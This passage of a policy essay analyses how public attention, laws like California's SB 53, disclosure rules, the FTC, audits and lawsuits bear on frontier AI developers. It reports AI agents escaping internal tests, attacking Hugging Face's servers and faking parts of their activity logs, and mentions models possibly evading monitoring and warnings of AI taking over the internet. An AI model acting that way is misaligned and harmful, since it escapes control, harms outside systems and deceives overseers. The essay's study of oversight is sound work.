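or 1% of its revenue. A bank that has built its software around a model can't switch in ten seconds, and it mostly cares about price, reliability and the security of its own data. The breakouts of summer 2026 may have made some businesses more nervous, since an agent that attacks one company's servers could attack theirs. But a bank can protect itself by asking for better safeguards on the version it buys, and has less reason to ask what happens in the developer's own tests.

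A company can weaken or drop a voluntary pledge whenever it wants. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all weakened theirs without asking anyone's permission, and the trackers could only record the change. OpenAI's agreement with California is harder to get out of because it can end only if both sides consent in writing.

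## Why awareness alone does not make AI safer

That agreement binds OpenAI even if everyone forgets the campaign that led to it. Public attention rarely produces anything so lasting. Campaigners who end their warnings with "stay informed" rely on attention itself to make AI safer, and there is a reasonable case that it can.

Executives who expect a reckless decision to reach the newspapers have a reason to avoid it. Warnings also draw a few people into the group that keeps reading bills and calling legislators after everyone else has lost interest. And when an accident creates an opportunity to pass new laws, politicians who already understand the problem can back a strong bill within weeks. Years of warnings that seem to change nothing may still be useful, because they build support before anyone needs it.

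September 2026 tested this theory under unusually good conditions, since the people giving the warnings ran the companies.

### Twelve weeks from 12 September

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He argued that developers must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that work on preventing harm had time to keep up. He also warned that rogue agents could take over the entire internet, perhaps within six months. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed with him within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

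The heads of four leading laboratories told the public that their own work was moving too fast, but none of them offered to stop. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Altman said progress would still be rapid, only slower than it could be, and that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown altogether. Still, the four heads' statements were a change from 2023, when campaigners asked for a six-month pause and got nothing.

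President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger of AI, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. He also called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy", and House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to him, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

The table shows what followed. The entries on Congress come from Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026), Everett and Gold's *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026), and Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Those on the White House come from Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026) and Stan's *White House says AI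 labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

| Date | Event | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 15 September | Senators Hawley and Blumenthal press for a vote on their AI bill | Proposal |
| 16 September | Senator John Kennedy plans to seek unanimous consent for a "kill switch" that companies would control | Proposal |
| 29 September | Senators Cruz and Klobuchar say their talks are at a standstill | Proposal, no agreed text |
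| 29 September | Trump and the heads of six companies sign an accord on internal controls and outside audits | Voluntary |
| Mid-October | The White House's AI task force adopts its charter | Administrative |
| November | Amodei publishes principles for AI legislation | Proposal |
| Early December | Members of Congress have three bills that would let the government block dangerous models | Proposals |
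| 3 December | The White House publishes deadlines that the six companies have accepted | Voluntary |

None of these events created a law. The accord came closest to a binding commitment, and Trump called it "morally binding". The companies have until 31 December to hire an external auditor and until the end of January to set minimum internal standards. But Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so they could report after the next generation of models is on sale.

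The three bills are more encouraging. In three months, politicians had moved from general calls for action to specific proposals. Hashim and colleagues call two of the bills the strongest and most comprehensive so far, and none of the three would override stricter state laws. One, the SAFE AI Act, would let officials limit how fast a company's models improve. It is the only bipartisan bill, with one Republican sponsor.

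Twelve weeks around an election is a short time in which to test whether Congress will act on AI. The House was about to leave for the campaign, and on 16 September Kennedy told Everett and Gold that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms. Congress can move faster when it wants to. In 2008 it passed a bank rescue 18 days after Lehman Brothers collapsed, a month before a presidential election. But that law spent money to stop a crisis that was already costing people their savings. Dodd-Frank, which regulated the banks, came 22 months after the collapse. After Enron's bankruptcy in December 2001, Congress took eight months to pass new rules on company accounts. Counting from September 2026, similar delays would put an AI law between May 2027 and July 2028.

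The September warnings may still produce a law, but they did not produce one quickly, which was their purpose. If Amodei's figure of six months is right, those twelve weeks were nearly half the time available.

### Information and conduct

In 1985 the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, urged scientists to explain their work to the public, partly in the hope that this would lead to better decisions. Sociologists, notably Brian Wynne, later criticised what they called the deficit model, the belief that people disagree with experts or behave unwisely because they lack information, and that supplying it will fix the problem.

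The evidence for that belief is poor. In 2008 Nick Allum and colleagues pooled nearly 200 surveys from 40 countries and found that people who knew more science were only slightly more favourable towards it. Dan Kahan and colleagues found in 2012 that the Americans who scored best on science and numeracy were the most divided about climate change along cultural lines, rather than the most worried about it.

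Frontier developers are a good test of the deficit model because nobody has more information about the dangers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) dates his own work on AI risk to 2016. Yet developers also had reasons to carry on. The companies kept racing for years, and OpenAI's executives kept to their testing schedule after their own staff had warned them about poor monitoring.

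Information does change some behaviour. American smoking fell after the Surgeon General's 1964 report on the dangers of cigarettes, but about a third of adults still smoked in 1980, and much of the later decline came from taxes and smoking bans.

Even people who decide to act often don't. In 2006, Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran reviewed 47 experiments that had changed what people intended to do, mostly about their health. An average shift in intention of 0.66 standard deviations produced a shift in behaviour of 0.36, a little over half as much. The gap is probably wider for political action, because its benefits are shared, while someone who exercises gets the benefit personally. Fewer than 3% of the British anti-Brexit group's supporters emailed their MP when it asked them to.

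Campaigners can narrow this gap. Before Pennsylvania's 2008 presidential primary, David Nickerson and Todd Rogers had callers ask voters what time they would vote, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. Turnout among the people they reached rose by about four percentage points. But making and paying for such calls takes an organisation as well as awareness.

Cruz and his Democratic partner, Klobuchar, apparently both wanted a bill, but that was not enough to get them to agree on a text. Cruz told Everett and Gold that he was frustrated and wanted to move forward, while Klobuchar was still negotiating.

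### Nobody wants to go first

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a large group with a shared interest often fails to pursue it. Everyone gets the benefit whether or not they helped, so each person is tempted to leave the work to others. This is less of a problem in a small group, because each member has enough at stake to act alone.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety law is worth $100 to each of 100 million households, or $10 billion in all, and would cost one company $1 billion. A phone call to a senator raises the law's chances by one in ten million. The caller's household can then expect to gain

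$100 / 10,000,000 = $0.00001,

or a thousandth of a cent, for ten minutes' work. If the company can lower the law's chances by five percentage points with $10 million of lobbying, it saves an expected $50 million. It will lobby and the household will watch television, though the law is worth ten times as much to the public as it costs the company.

Fortune (2026) reported that technology billionaires had persuaded Trump in May 2026 not to sign an order on AI, while repeated polls showed that most Americans, including most Republicans, feared AI's effects. But the billionaires may have won only a delay or softer wording. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that by 2 June Trump had signed an order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release.

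Olson's argument also depends on people counting only their own gain. A caller who cares equally about all 100 million households should value the call at $10 billion / 10,000,000 = $1,000, far more than most people earn in ten minutes. People do vote, march and telephone, so many of them evidently care about more than themselves. Campaigners have to find those people, who are a minority of the population.

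The laboratories have a collective action problem of their own, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described six weeks before Amodei's essay. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Awareness of the danger can change these incentives. In the table below, again with invented numbers, the first figure in each cell is what a laboratory gains if it ignores the danger. The second is what it gains if its executives have come to believe that any race, whoever runs it, reduces its gain by 1.5.

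| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Laboratory slows** | 3, then 3 | 1, then −0.5 |
| **Laboratory races** | 4, then 2.5 | 2, then 0.5 |

At first the laboratory should race in both columns. Once its executives believe in the danger, they should slow down if the rival does (3 beats 2.5), but still race if the rival races (0.5 beats −0.5). The dilemma has become a problem of trust. If *p* is the chance that the rival slows, slowing is the better choice when

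3*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) > 2.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), so *p* > 2/3.

A slowdown may be achievable with one rival. If there are five, and any one of them can spoil it, a 90% chance that each cooperates gives a 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 chance that all of them do, which isn't enough.

This is fairly close to what the executives said in September. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes leaders who see a race they can't safely slow on their own. Amodei wrote that democracies could slow only by as much as their lead over China allowed. The investor David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said a refusal would show that they wanted rules that suited them. But he ignores the second column of the table, and a laboratory that sincerely fears the race may still decline to drop out alone.

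AI companies can take some safety steps without their rivals' agreement. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators offices, badges and laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). By late September OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models. The pause came soon after several serious security failures at the company, which may have done more to prompt it than any essay did.

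### Tired of warnings, and suspicious of them

People who hear repeated alarms may stop responding, especially when nothing seems to follow. The best evidence comes from tornado warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States with higher false-alarm rates. A one-standard-deviation rise in the rate was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths.

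AI warnings are particularly exposed to this, because even a correct one will usually look false. If the true risk of a disaster is 10% a year and an expert says so for three years, the chance that nothing happens in that time is 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, so the expert will probably look foolish despite being right. Amodei said that a takeover of the internet *could* come within six months. If it hasn't by the middle of March 2027, some people will remember his warning as a failed prediction.

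So far, the public shows little sign of fatigue with warnings about AI. Experts have issued them for a decade, yet Jacob Coxon's resignation post in September 2026 drew far more views than similar posts in 2024 and early 2026. Incidents probably explain much of this, since a warning sounds fresher after an AI agent has hacked a real company. Anthony Downs's issue-attention cycle suggests that interest will eventually fade, but not when.

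Distrust is the more immediate problem. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 74% of Americans said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies. Executives who call their products dangerous also have something to gain. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the two companies seemed to want public favour and a say in their own safety rules. Both companies also needed to raise money and planned to sell shares to the public.

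Listeners tend to believe people who argue against their own interests. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, a convicted criminal was much more persuasive when he argued for stronger prosecutors than when he argued for weaker ones. It is hard to tell whether Altman was arguing against his own interests on 12 September. Delaying OpenAI's share sale, as he did that week, looks costly, but telling investors that your product may soon be too powerful to control looks less so.

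People can distrust AI executives and still take their warning seriously. In *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), the director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future wanted strict regulation because the companies could not be trusted to regulate themselves. That is a sensible response, and the public record of AI agents breaking into other companies' systems supports it without relying on any executive's word. But people who are told not to trust the executives may not go on to take the danger seriously.

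### What outsiders can't see

Public attention deters only conduct that someone might discover. Suppose a developer saves $50 million by skipping a safety test but would lose $500 million in a scandal if people found out. Skipping the test pays whenever the chance of discovery is below 10%. Users quickly notice if a public chatbot gives children dangerous advice, so the chance of discovery might be 60%, and the developer would be better off running the test. For an unreleased model that five employees know about, the chance might be 5%, so the developer would still expect to save money by skipping it.

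Greater public concern makes a scandal cost more but doesn't make discovery more likely. If the chance of discovery is 5%, a scandal would have to cost more than $1 billion to deter anyone. Public concern may therefore lead to more careful chatbots but no change in the internal tests from which agents escaped in the summer of 2026.

The public can't see much of what the government does either. Federal officials finished their framework for testing frontier models in August, but the White House had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders didn't know which models it covered or who was allowed to read it. There are good reasons to hide some test questions, since a developer could train a model to pass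 them. But voters who don't know which models the government tests have little basis for objecting that it tests too few.

Even well-informed voters may not be able to get laws passed and in force quickly enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. He writes that in four years AI models went from hardly being able to program to doing most of the programming at leading developers. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in June 2027, most of it would take effect 18 months later, in December 2028. The bill allows emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, which would help if officials recognised the emergency.

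Congress usually acts after a disaster. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Senator Mark Warner told the Associated Press. Aviation became safe partly this way. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft and Boeing changed it. Regulators might be unable to take an AI system out of service if it had copied itself across the internet.

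The breakouts of 2026 matter here because the companies recovered from them and the public heard about them. If more failures of that size come before an irreversible one, legislators may get a chance to act in time, though this is not guaranteed.

Most of the world's people also can't vote for the governments that have authority over the leading AI developers. Most of those developers are in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population. Their main competitors are in China, which doesn't hold competitive national elections. People elsewhere can press their own governments, and the EU can set conditions for selling a model to Europeans. But Europeans who worry about an unreleased model in San Francisco have to rely on Americans to share their concern.

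### When attention does harm

The political scientist Murray Edelman argued in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) that governments often calm the public with gestures while organised interests keep what they want. The September accord partly fits this pattern. Trump told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", which could persuade people that the government had dealt with the problem. Kennedy's proposed kill switch would have stayed in the companies' hands.

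But a weak measure can lead to a stronger one. The accord says that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time, and the companies have since accepted deadlines that any journalist can check. It is much easier to tell whether each company has hired an auditor by 31 December than whether it is being responsible.

Attention can also go to the wrong danger. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk had drawn attention away from present dangers, such as military AI systems that already kill people. Some safety campaigners complain, conversely, that concern about data centres' water use draws attention away from existential risk. Both complaints assume that attention to one danger leaves less for another. That is true of a senator with limited time, but less obviously true of the public, and a single bill can address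 both kinds of danger, as the SAFE AI Act does by covering runaway development and liability for harm to third parties.

Polarisation might do more lasting damage. Once Trump calls the risk a "HOAX" designed to help China, a Republican who worries about it has to disagree with him. American opinion on climate change divided by party in the 1990s and 2000s even as coverage of the science grew, and Kahan's results suggest that better information won't reunite people. Opinion on AI hasn't divided this way yet. Fortune reported that more than 60 Trump supporters, including Steve Bannon, signed a letter in May urging him to test and approve powerful models before release.

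Finally, warnings about AI can attract people and money to it. OpenAI and Anthropic were both started by people who were worried about AI and decided to build it themselves. In 2023 Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known person warning of AI catastrophe, had done more than anyone to accelerate the field, by interesting people in it and helping DeepMind find early funding. Altman may have been teasing, but his account of the history is roughly right.

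This objection was stronger in 2010 than it is now. Axios reports that about 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, so few investors can still need a warning to learn that AI matters. Governments may be a more dangerous audience. A leader who hears that AI could overpower humanity may conclude that it could also overpower a rival country, and decide to build it first.

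## Institutions that make public attention last

Campaigners have good reason to use the public's attention, while they have it, to establish measures that work without it, such as an inspection office, a reporting duty or a right to sue.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways for Congress to supervise government agencies. In police-patrol oversight, Congress inspects a sample of an agency's work, whether or not anyone has complained. In fire-alarm oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups the means to spot violations and seek a remedy, then waits to hear from them.

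Critics had accused Congress of neglecting oversight because it did so little patrolling for problems. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that legislators sensibly prefer to respond to alarms raised by other people. Legislators on patrol would spend much of their time examining conduct that bothers nobody, whereas a person who complains has already done the work of finding a problem. The legislator who fixes it also gets the credit.

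Citizens can help governments oversee AI companies only if they can learn that something has gone wrong and have somewhere to report it. The official who receives the report needs the power to order a change or seek a penalty, and a duty to reply. Lawmakers can easily leave out that duty, and without it the official can ignore the report.

The official also has to believe the alarm. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) examined when legislators can learn from other people's reports. In its theory, an alarm is more credible if the person raising it would suffer for lying or has given something up to speak. A researcher who gives up nearly $2 million to keep the right to criticise OpenAI clearly meets the second condition.

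The main objection to relying on alarms is that they usually come only after noticeable harm. KQED reports that in July 2026, Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack by OpenAI's agents days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own tests. A victim with weaker monitoring might have missed it. If a system did irreversible damage the first time it escaped, an alarm would come too late.

Patrols can deter conduct that outsiders would miss. In the earlier example, a developer saved $50 million by skipping a safety test because it ran only a 5% risk of a $500 million scandal. Suppose inspectors also check one test in eight at random and always spot a missing one. The chance of discovery becomes

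1 − 0.95 × 0.875 ≈ 0.17,

so the expected cost of skipping the test rises from $25 million to about $84 million, and the developer should run it. This works even in a year when nobody is reading about AI. But it takes inspectors who understand frontier models, and the companies are trying to hire the same people.

### Toxic chemicals and restaurant grades

Disclosure laws are a cheaper way to improve the odds of discovery, because they make companies publish information that outsiders can use. The best-known American example is the Toxics Release Inventory. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every year, factories have to report how many pounds of each listed chemical they release.

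In a 1995 article, James Hamilton studied the government's first publication of the figures, in June 1989. He found that journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher emissions, and that the companies in his sample lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value on the day of publication, evidently because investors had learned something new. In 1997, Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the companies whose shares had fallen most went on to cut their reported emissions by more than others in their industries.

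Companies reported those emissions themselves, however, and some of the improvement may not have been real. In 2006 Hamilton and Scott de Marchi compared companies' figures for lead and nitric acid with readings from government air monitors, and found that the readings did not show the large drops the companies had reported.

The most cited evidence that disclosure protects people comes from restaurants in Los Angeles. In late 1997 a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens, and within months the county required restaurants to post a letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection. The grades stayed in restaurant windows after viewers' attention had moved elsewhere. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores had risen, customers had become more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food poisoning had fallen by 20%.

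The result for hospital admissions has not held up. In 2019 Daniel Ho and two colleagues showed that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before the grades began, and that illness fell as the outbreak ended. When they ran the same test on nearby counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect. Ho had also found in 2012 that almost every restaurant in San Diego got an A, so diners could learn very little from the grade. The grades may still have changed where people ate and how carefully restaurants cleaned, but they are no longer good evidence that disclosure prevents illness.

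In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared many such disclosure schemes and found that they work best when the information fits into a decision people already make. For example, a diner sees a restaurant's grade while choosing where to eat, and can go elsewhere if it is poor. Disclosure tends to fail when people can't compare the figures or have no alternative, or when the company chooses what to measure.

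AI companies' safety documents have all these problems. Each frontier developer defines its own risk thresholds, and the danger of losing control of a model has no common unit like the pounds that factories report. Switching chatbots doesn't let anyone opt out of the risk from a model that a company is testing internally. Specialists can make better use of the documents, as the Midas Project did when it compared OpenAI's releases with the company's published commitments. The usefulness of AI disclosure probably depends less on a well-informed public than on a few dozen persistent readers and an official willing to listen to them.

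### What the law makes developers report

California, New York and the EU all require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The California column below is based on the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025).

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
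| Incidents go to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the state's financial regulator | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What the public sees | Frameworks, a report on each released model, yearly anonymised totals | Frameworks, a report on each released model, yearly reports from the new office | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where necessary |
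| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, the European maximum is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

Under SB 53, a developer that discovers an incident decides for itself whether the law covers it. If so, it sends California's Office of Emergency Services a report that gives the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a "short and plain" description, and says whether the model was in internal use. The office must review the report and may pass it to the governor, legislators or federal officials. Large developers also send the office confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

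The public can't get any of these reports through a records request. From January 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary with the companies' names removed. So few companies are large enough to be covered that, to keep them anonymous, the office may have to leave out most of the useful details.

Members of the public can also send in reports, through a confidential portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The office "shall" review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public, so Californians who send one have no guarantee that the office will review it.

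### The law's first test

The attack on Hugging Face was the first prominent test of these reporting duties, and California's did not apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. California's SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's new law use the same four-category definition of a critical safety incident. Three categories require actual harm, such as an injury, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

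Arnold and Llerena point out that an investigator often needs details of an incident to tell whether it involved deception or increased the risk. A law meant to produce those details shouldn't require companies to have them before they report. Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report unexpected dangerous behaviour and security failures even when nobody has been hurt, and would let officials demand more detail.

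An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Later that month, the outside investigators published their findings, which included evidence that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks much more like deceiving the developer, so the fourth category was harder to rule out than it had seemed at the hearing. The office still told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

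Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The law's framework provisions have at least given critics something to cite. In February, Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026) accused OpenAI of rating a new model as high-risk and then arguing that its own safety plan did not apply. The website is anonymous, and its article does not establish that OpenAI broke the law.

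OpenAI now wants a stronger SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It may have concluded that the state needs to know about such incidents, that stricter rules would be harder on smaller rivals, or both. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment and colleagues, argues for more patience with the law because governments know too little to write detailed rules. It says California should first make companies produce evidence and build up the state's ability to check it. That plan is reasonable, but the state can't learn much from incidents that companies don't have to report.

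The European code looks more likely to cover an attack like this, because it gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But it is unclear how far the AI Act applies to models that a company has not yet put on the European market, and the agents in this attack included an unreleased model. New York's law has not yet taken effect, so it has no track record.

### Which employees the law protects

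Even when the reporting duty doesn't apply, officials may still hear from an employee. SB 53 forbids developers to punish a "covered employee" for reporting concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The employee must reasonably believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or is breaking the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

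The whistleblower protections in California's AI law cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer who happens to discover a danger while training a model may not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law still protects any employee who reports a violation to the authorities.

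Legal protection also depends on whom the employee tells. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in September would probably count as covered employees, but SB 53's list of protected recipients doesn't include journalists or outside evaluators. New York relies on its general labour law. EU law goes further and can protect someone who goes public if the authorities haven't acted in time or the danger is imminent. National authorities there normally have three months to tell a whistleblower what they have done.

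### The Federal Trade Commission

While Congress was discussing new AI laws in the autumn of 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used a law that has let it act against unfair or deceptive business practices since 1938. The FTC can demand documents and testimony before it brings a case.

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, a day after the White House accepted voluntary promises from the industry. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported.

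A company that ignores the FTC can end up in court, but when Rep. Casar's office sent Anthropic a letter asking whether its models had disabled or evaded monitoring during its own incidents, Anthropic could decide how much to say.

It isn't clear what started the FTC's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI. The agency told CBS News only that it began in the summer (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Walker (2026) reports in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that it was already under way when OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, so that disclosure can't have caused it. Public fear isn't an obvious cause either. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has accused AI companies of trying to panic Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors, and he may be investigating the companies partly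 because he distrusts their warnings.

By early December the FTC had announced no charges or settlement. It usually can't fine a company for a first offence under this power, but it can negotiate an order that typically lasts 20 years and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook agreed to a privacy order that took effect in 2012, and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. A similar order could bind an AI developer long after the public has forgotten why it was imposed.

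But this FTC power is meant for consumer protection. If a developer truthfully says that its next model might be catastrophic, it has not deceived anyone, and lawyers would have to argue that building the model is unfair. The agency is also close to the White House. President Trump fired its Democratic commissioners, and senators questioned its independence at a hearing (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Senators Press FTC Members on Independence from Trump at Hearing*). Ferguson co-chairs Trump's AI task force. A president could push the FTC to drop a case against a friendly company or pursue one against a critic.

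State attorneys general are harder for a single politician to control, because there are more than fifty, counting the territories. On 26 September, Axios reported that companies and researchers were examining tens of thousands of potential security incidents. Two days later, Walker writes, Florida's attorney general cited that report when he asked a court to restrain OpenAI. This alarm had every necessary part, since reporters supplied the information, an official had the power to sue, and the court had to rule on the request.

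### Audits that companies don't control

Independent audits need much less public attention than alarms, because the auditor comes back every year whether or not there has been a scandal. The danger is that the company pays for a favourable answer. While Facebook was under its FTC order, the accounting firm PwC reported that Facebook's privacy controls were working during a period in which the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica held data on tens of millions of users.

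In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a way to make pollution audits more reliable at 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was breaking the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

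AI audits are closer to the old system in Gujarat. OpenAI chose to let METR and Redwood Research in, and they agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. In *The people building the most powerful AI*, Carson (2026) argues for guaranteed access alongside government examiners, and for a duty to preserve the agents' logs. Carson is an advocate who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, but even a completely independent auditor would have little to check without the logs.

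The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, but the final law doesn't. Governor Gavin Newsom has since signed two laws that prepare for such audits. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. SB 813 provides for independent verification organisations, which the Assembly describes as "effectively super-auditors". Neither law has much effect on a developer that has no duty to hire an auditor.

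On 18 November 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom recommended mandatory independent testing of AI systems both during training and after release, wider incident reporting, and a state power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Two years earlier, he had vetoed a bill that included mandatory audits and a shutdown requirement. He leaves office in January 2027, so the next governor and the legislature will decide what happens to the recommendations.

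Even a mandatory system could run short of auditors, because few people are qualified to check a frontier model. Those people also move between governments, research groups and companies. By the time *Trust but Verify* came out, one of its writers had moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, another to Anthropic, and one of its advisers to OpenAI. This doesn't mean that any of them wrote to please a future employer. But an auditor who hopes to work for a developer may hesitate to fail its model, and banning auditors from taking such jobs for a few years afterwards would make them even harder to recruit.

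### Lawsuits

Liability depends very little on public attention, because someone who has lost money or a relative has a reason to sue even without press coverage. Lawyers may work for a share of the damages, and insurers may demand better safeguards before they cover a developer. Courts can also force companies to hand over documents that reporters would never see.

But a settlement can keep those documents private. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Megan Garcia and other families, which may have been best for the families but meant that no jury heard the evidence. Companies can also use their terms of service to send customers to private arbitration, or lobby to limit liability. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that legislators traded away liability provisions in SB 53. As a result, only the attorney general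 can seek fines under its reporting rules.

The threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected harm to everyone is

0.01 × $5 trillion = $50 billion,

but the most the company can expect to lose is 0.01 × $500 billion = $5 billion. If a precaution costs $10 billion and removes the risk, society should want it and the developer's shareholders should not. A legal duty to carry insurance would narrow the gap, but no insurer could cover the whole $5 trillion. And if AI killed most of humanity, there would be nobody left to sue.

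### Permanent citizens' councils

After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil along the Alaskan coast in 1989, Congress blamed complacency in industry and government, and part of its response was to give local people a permanent role. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 provided for a citizens' council in Prince William Sound, with members from fishing groups, Alaska Native communities and nearby towns. The oil industry has to fund the council, whose staff study tanker traffic and spill plans even in years when the public isn't thinking about them. The council can't order a company to do anything, but it campaigned successfully to keep two tugs escorting loaded tankers.

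East Belgium has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019, with members chosen by lot, and its parliament must explain why it rejects a recommendation. A similar council for AI could read incident reports under a duty of confidentiality, commission its own experts and publish questions that a regulator had to answer. It would need some continuing public attention, since officials can safely ignore advice that nobody else reads. Companies could capture it by supplying all its briefings, and industry funding would make that easier unless a law fixed the amount.

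SB 53 provides for a 14-member consortium to plan a public computing cluster for AI research, with three seats for labour organisations and three for ethicists, consumer advocates and similar groups. The consortium can start work only if legislators fund it, so they could easily block it by withholding the money. It must dissolve as soon as it has delivered its report.
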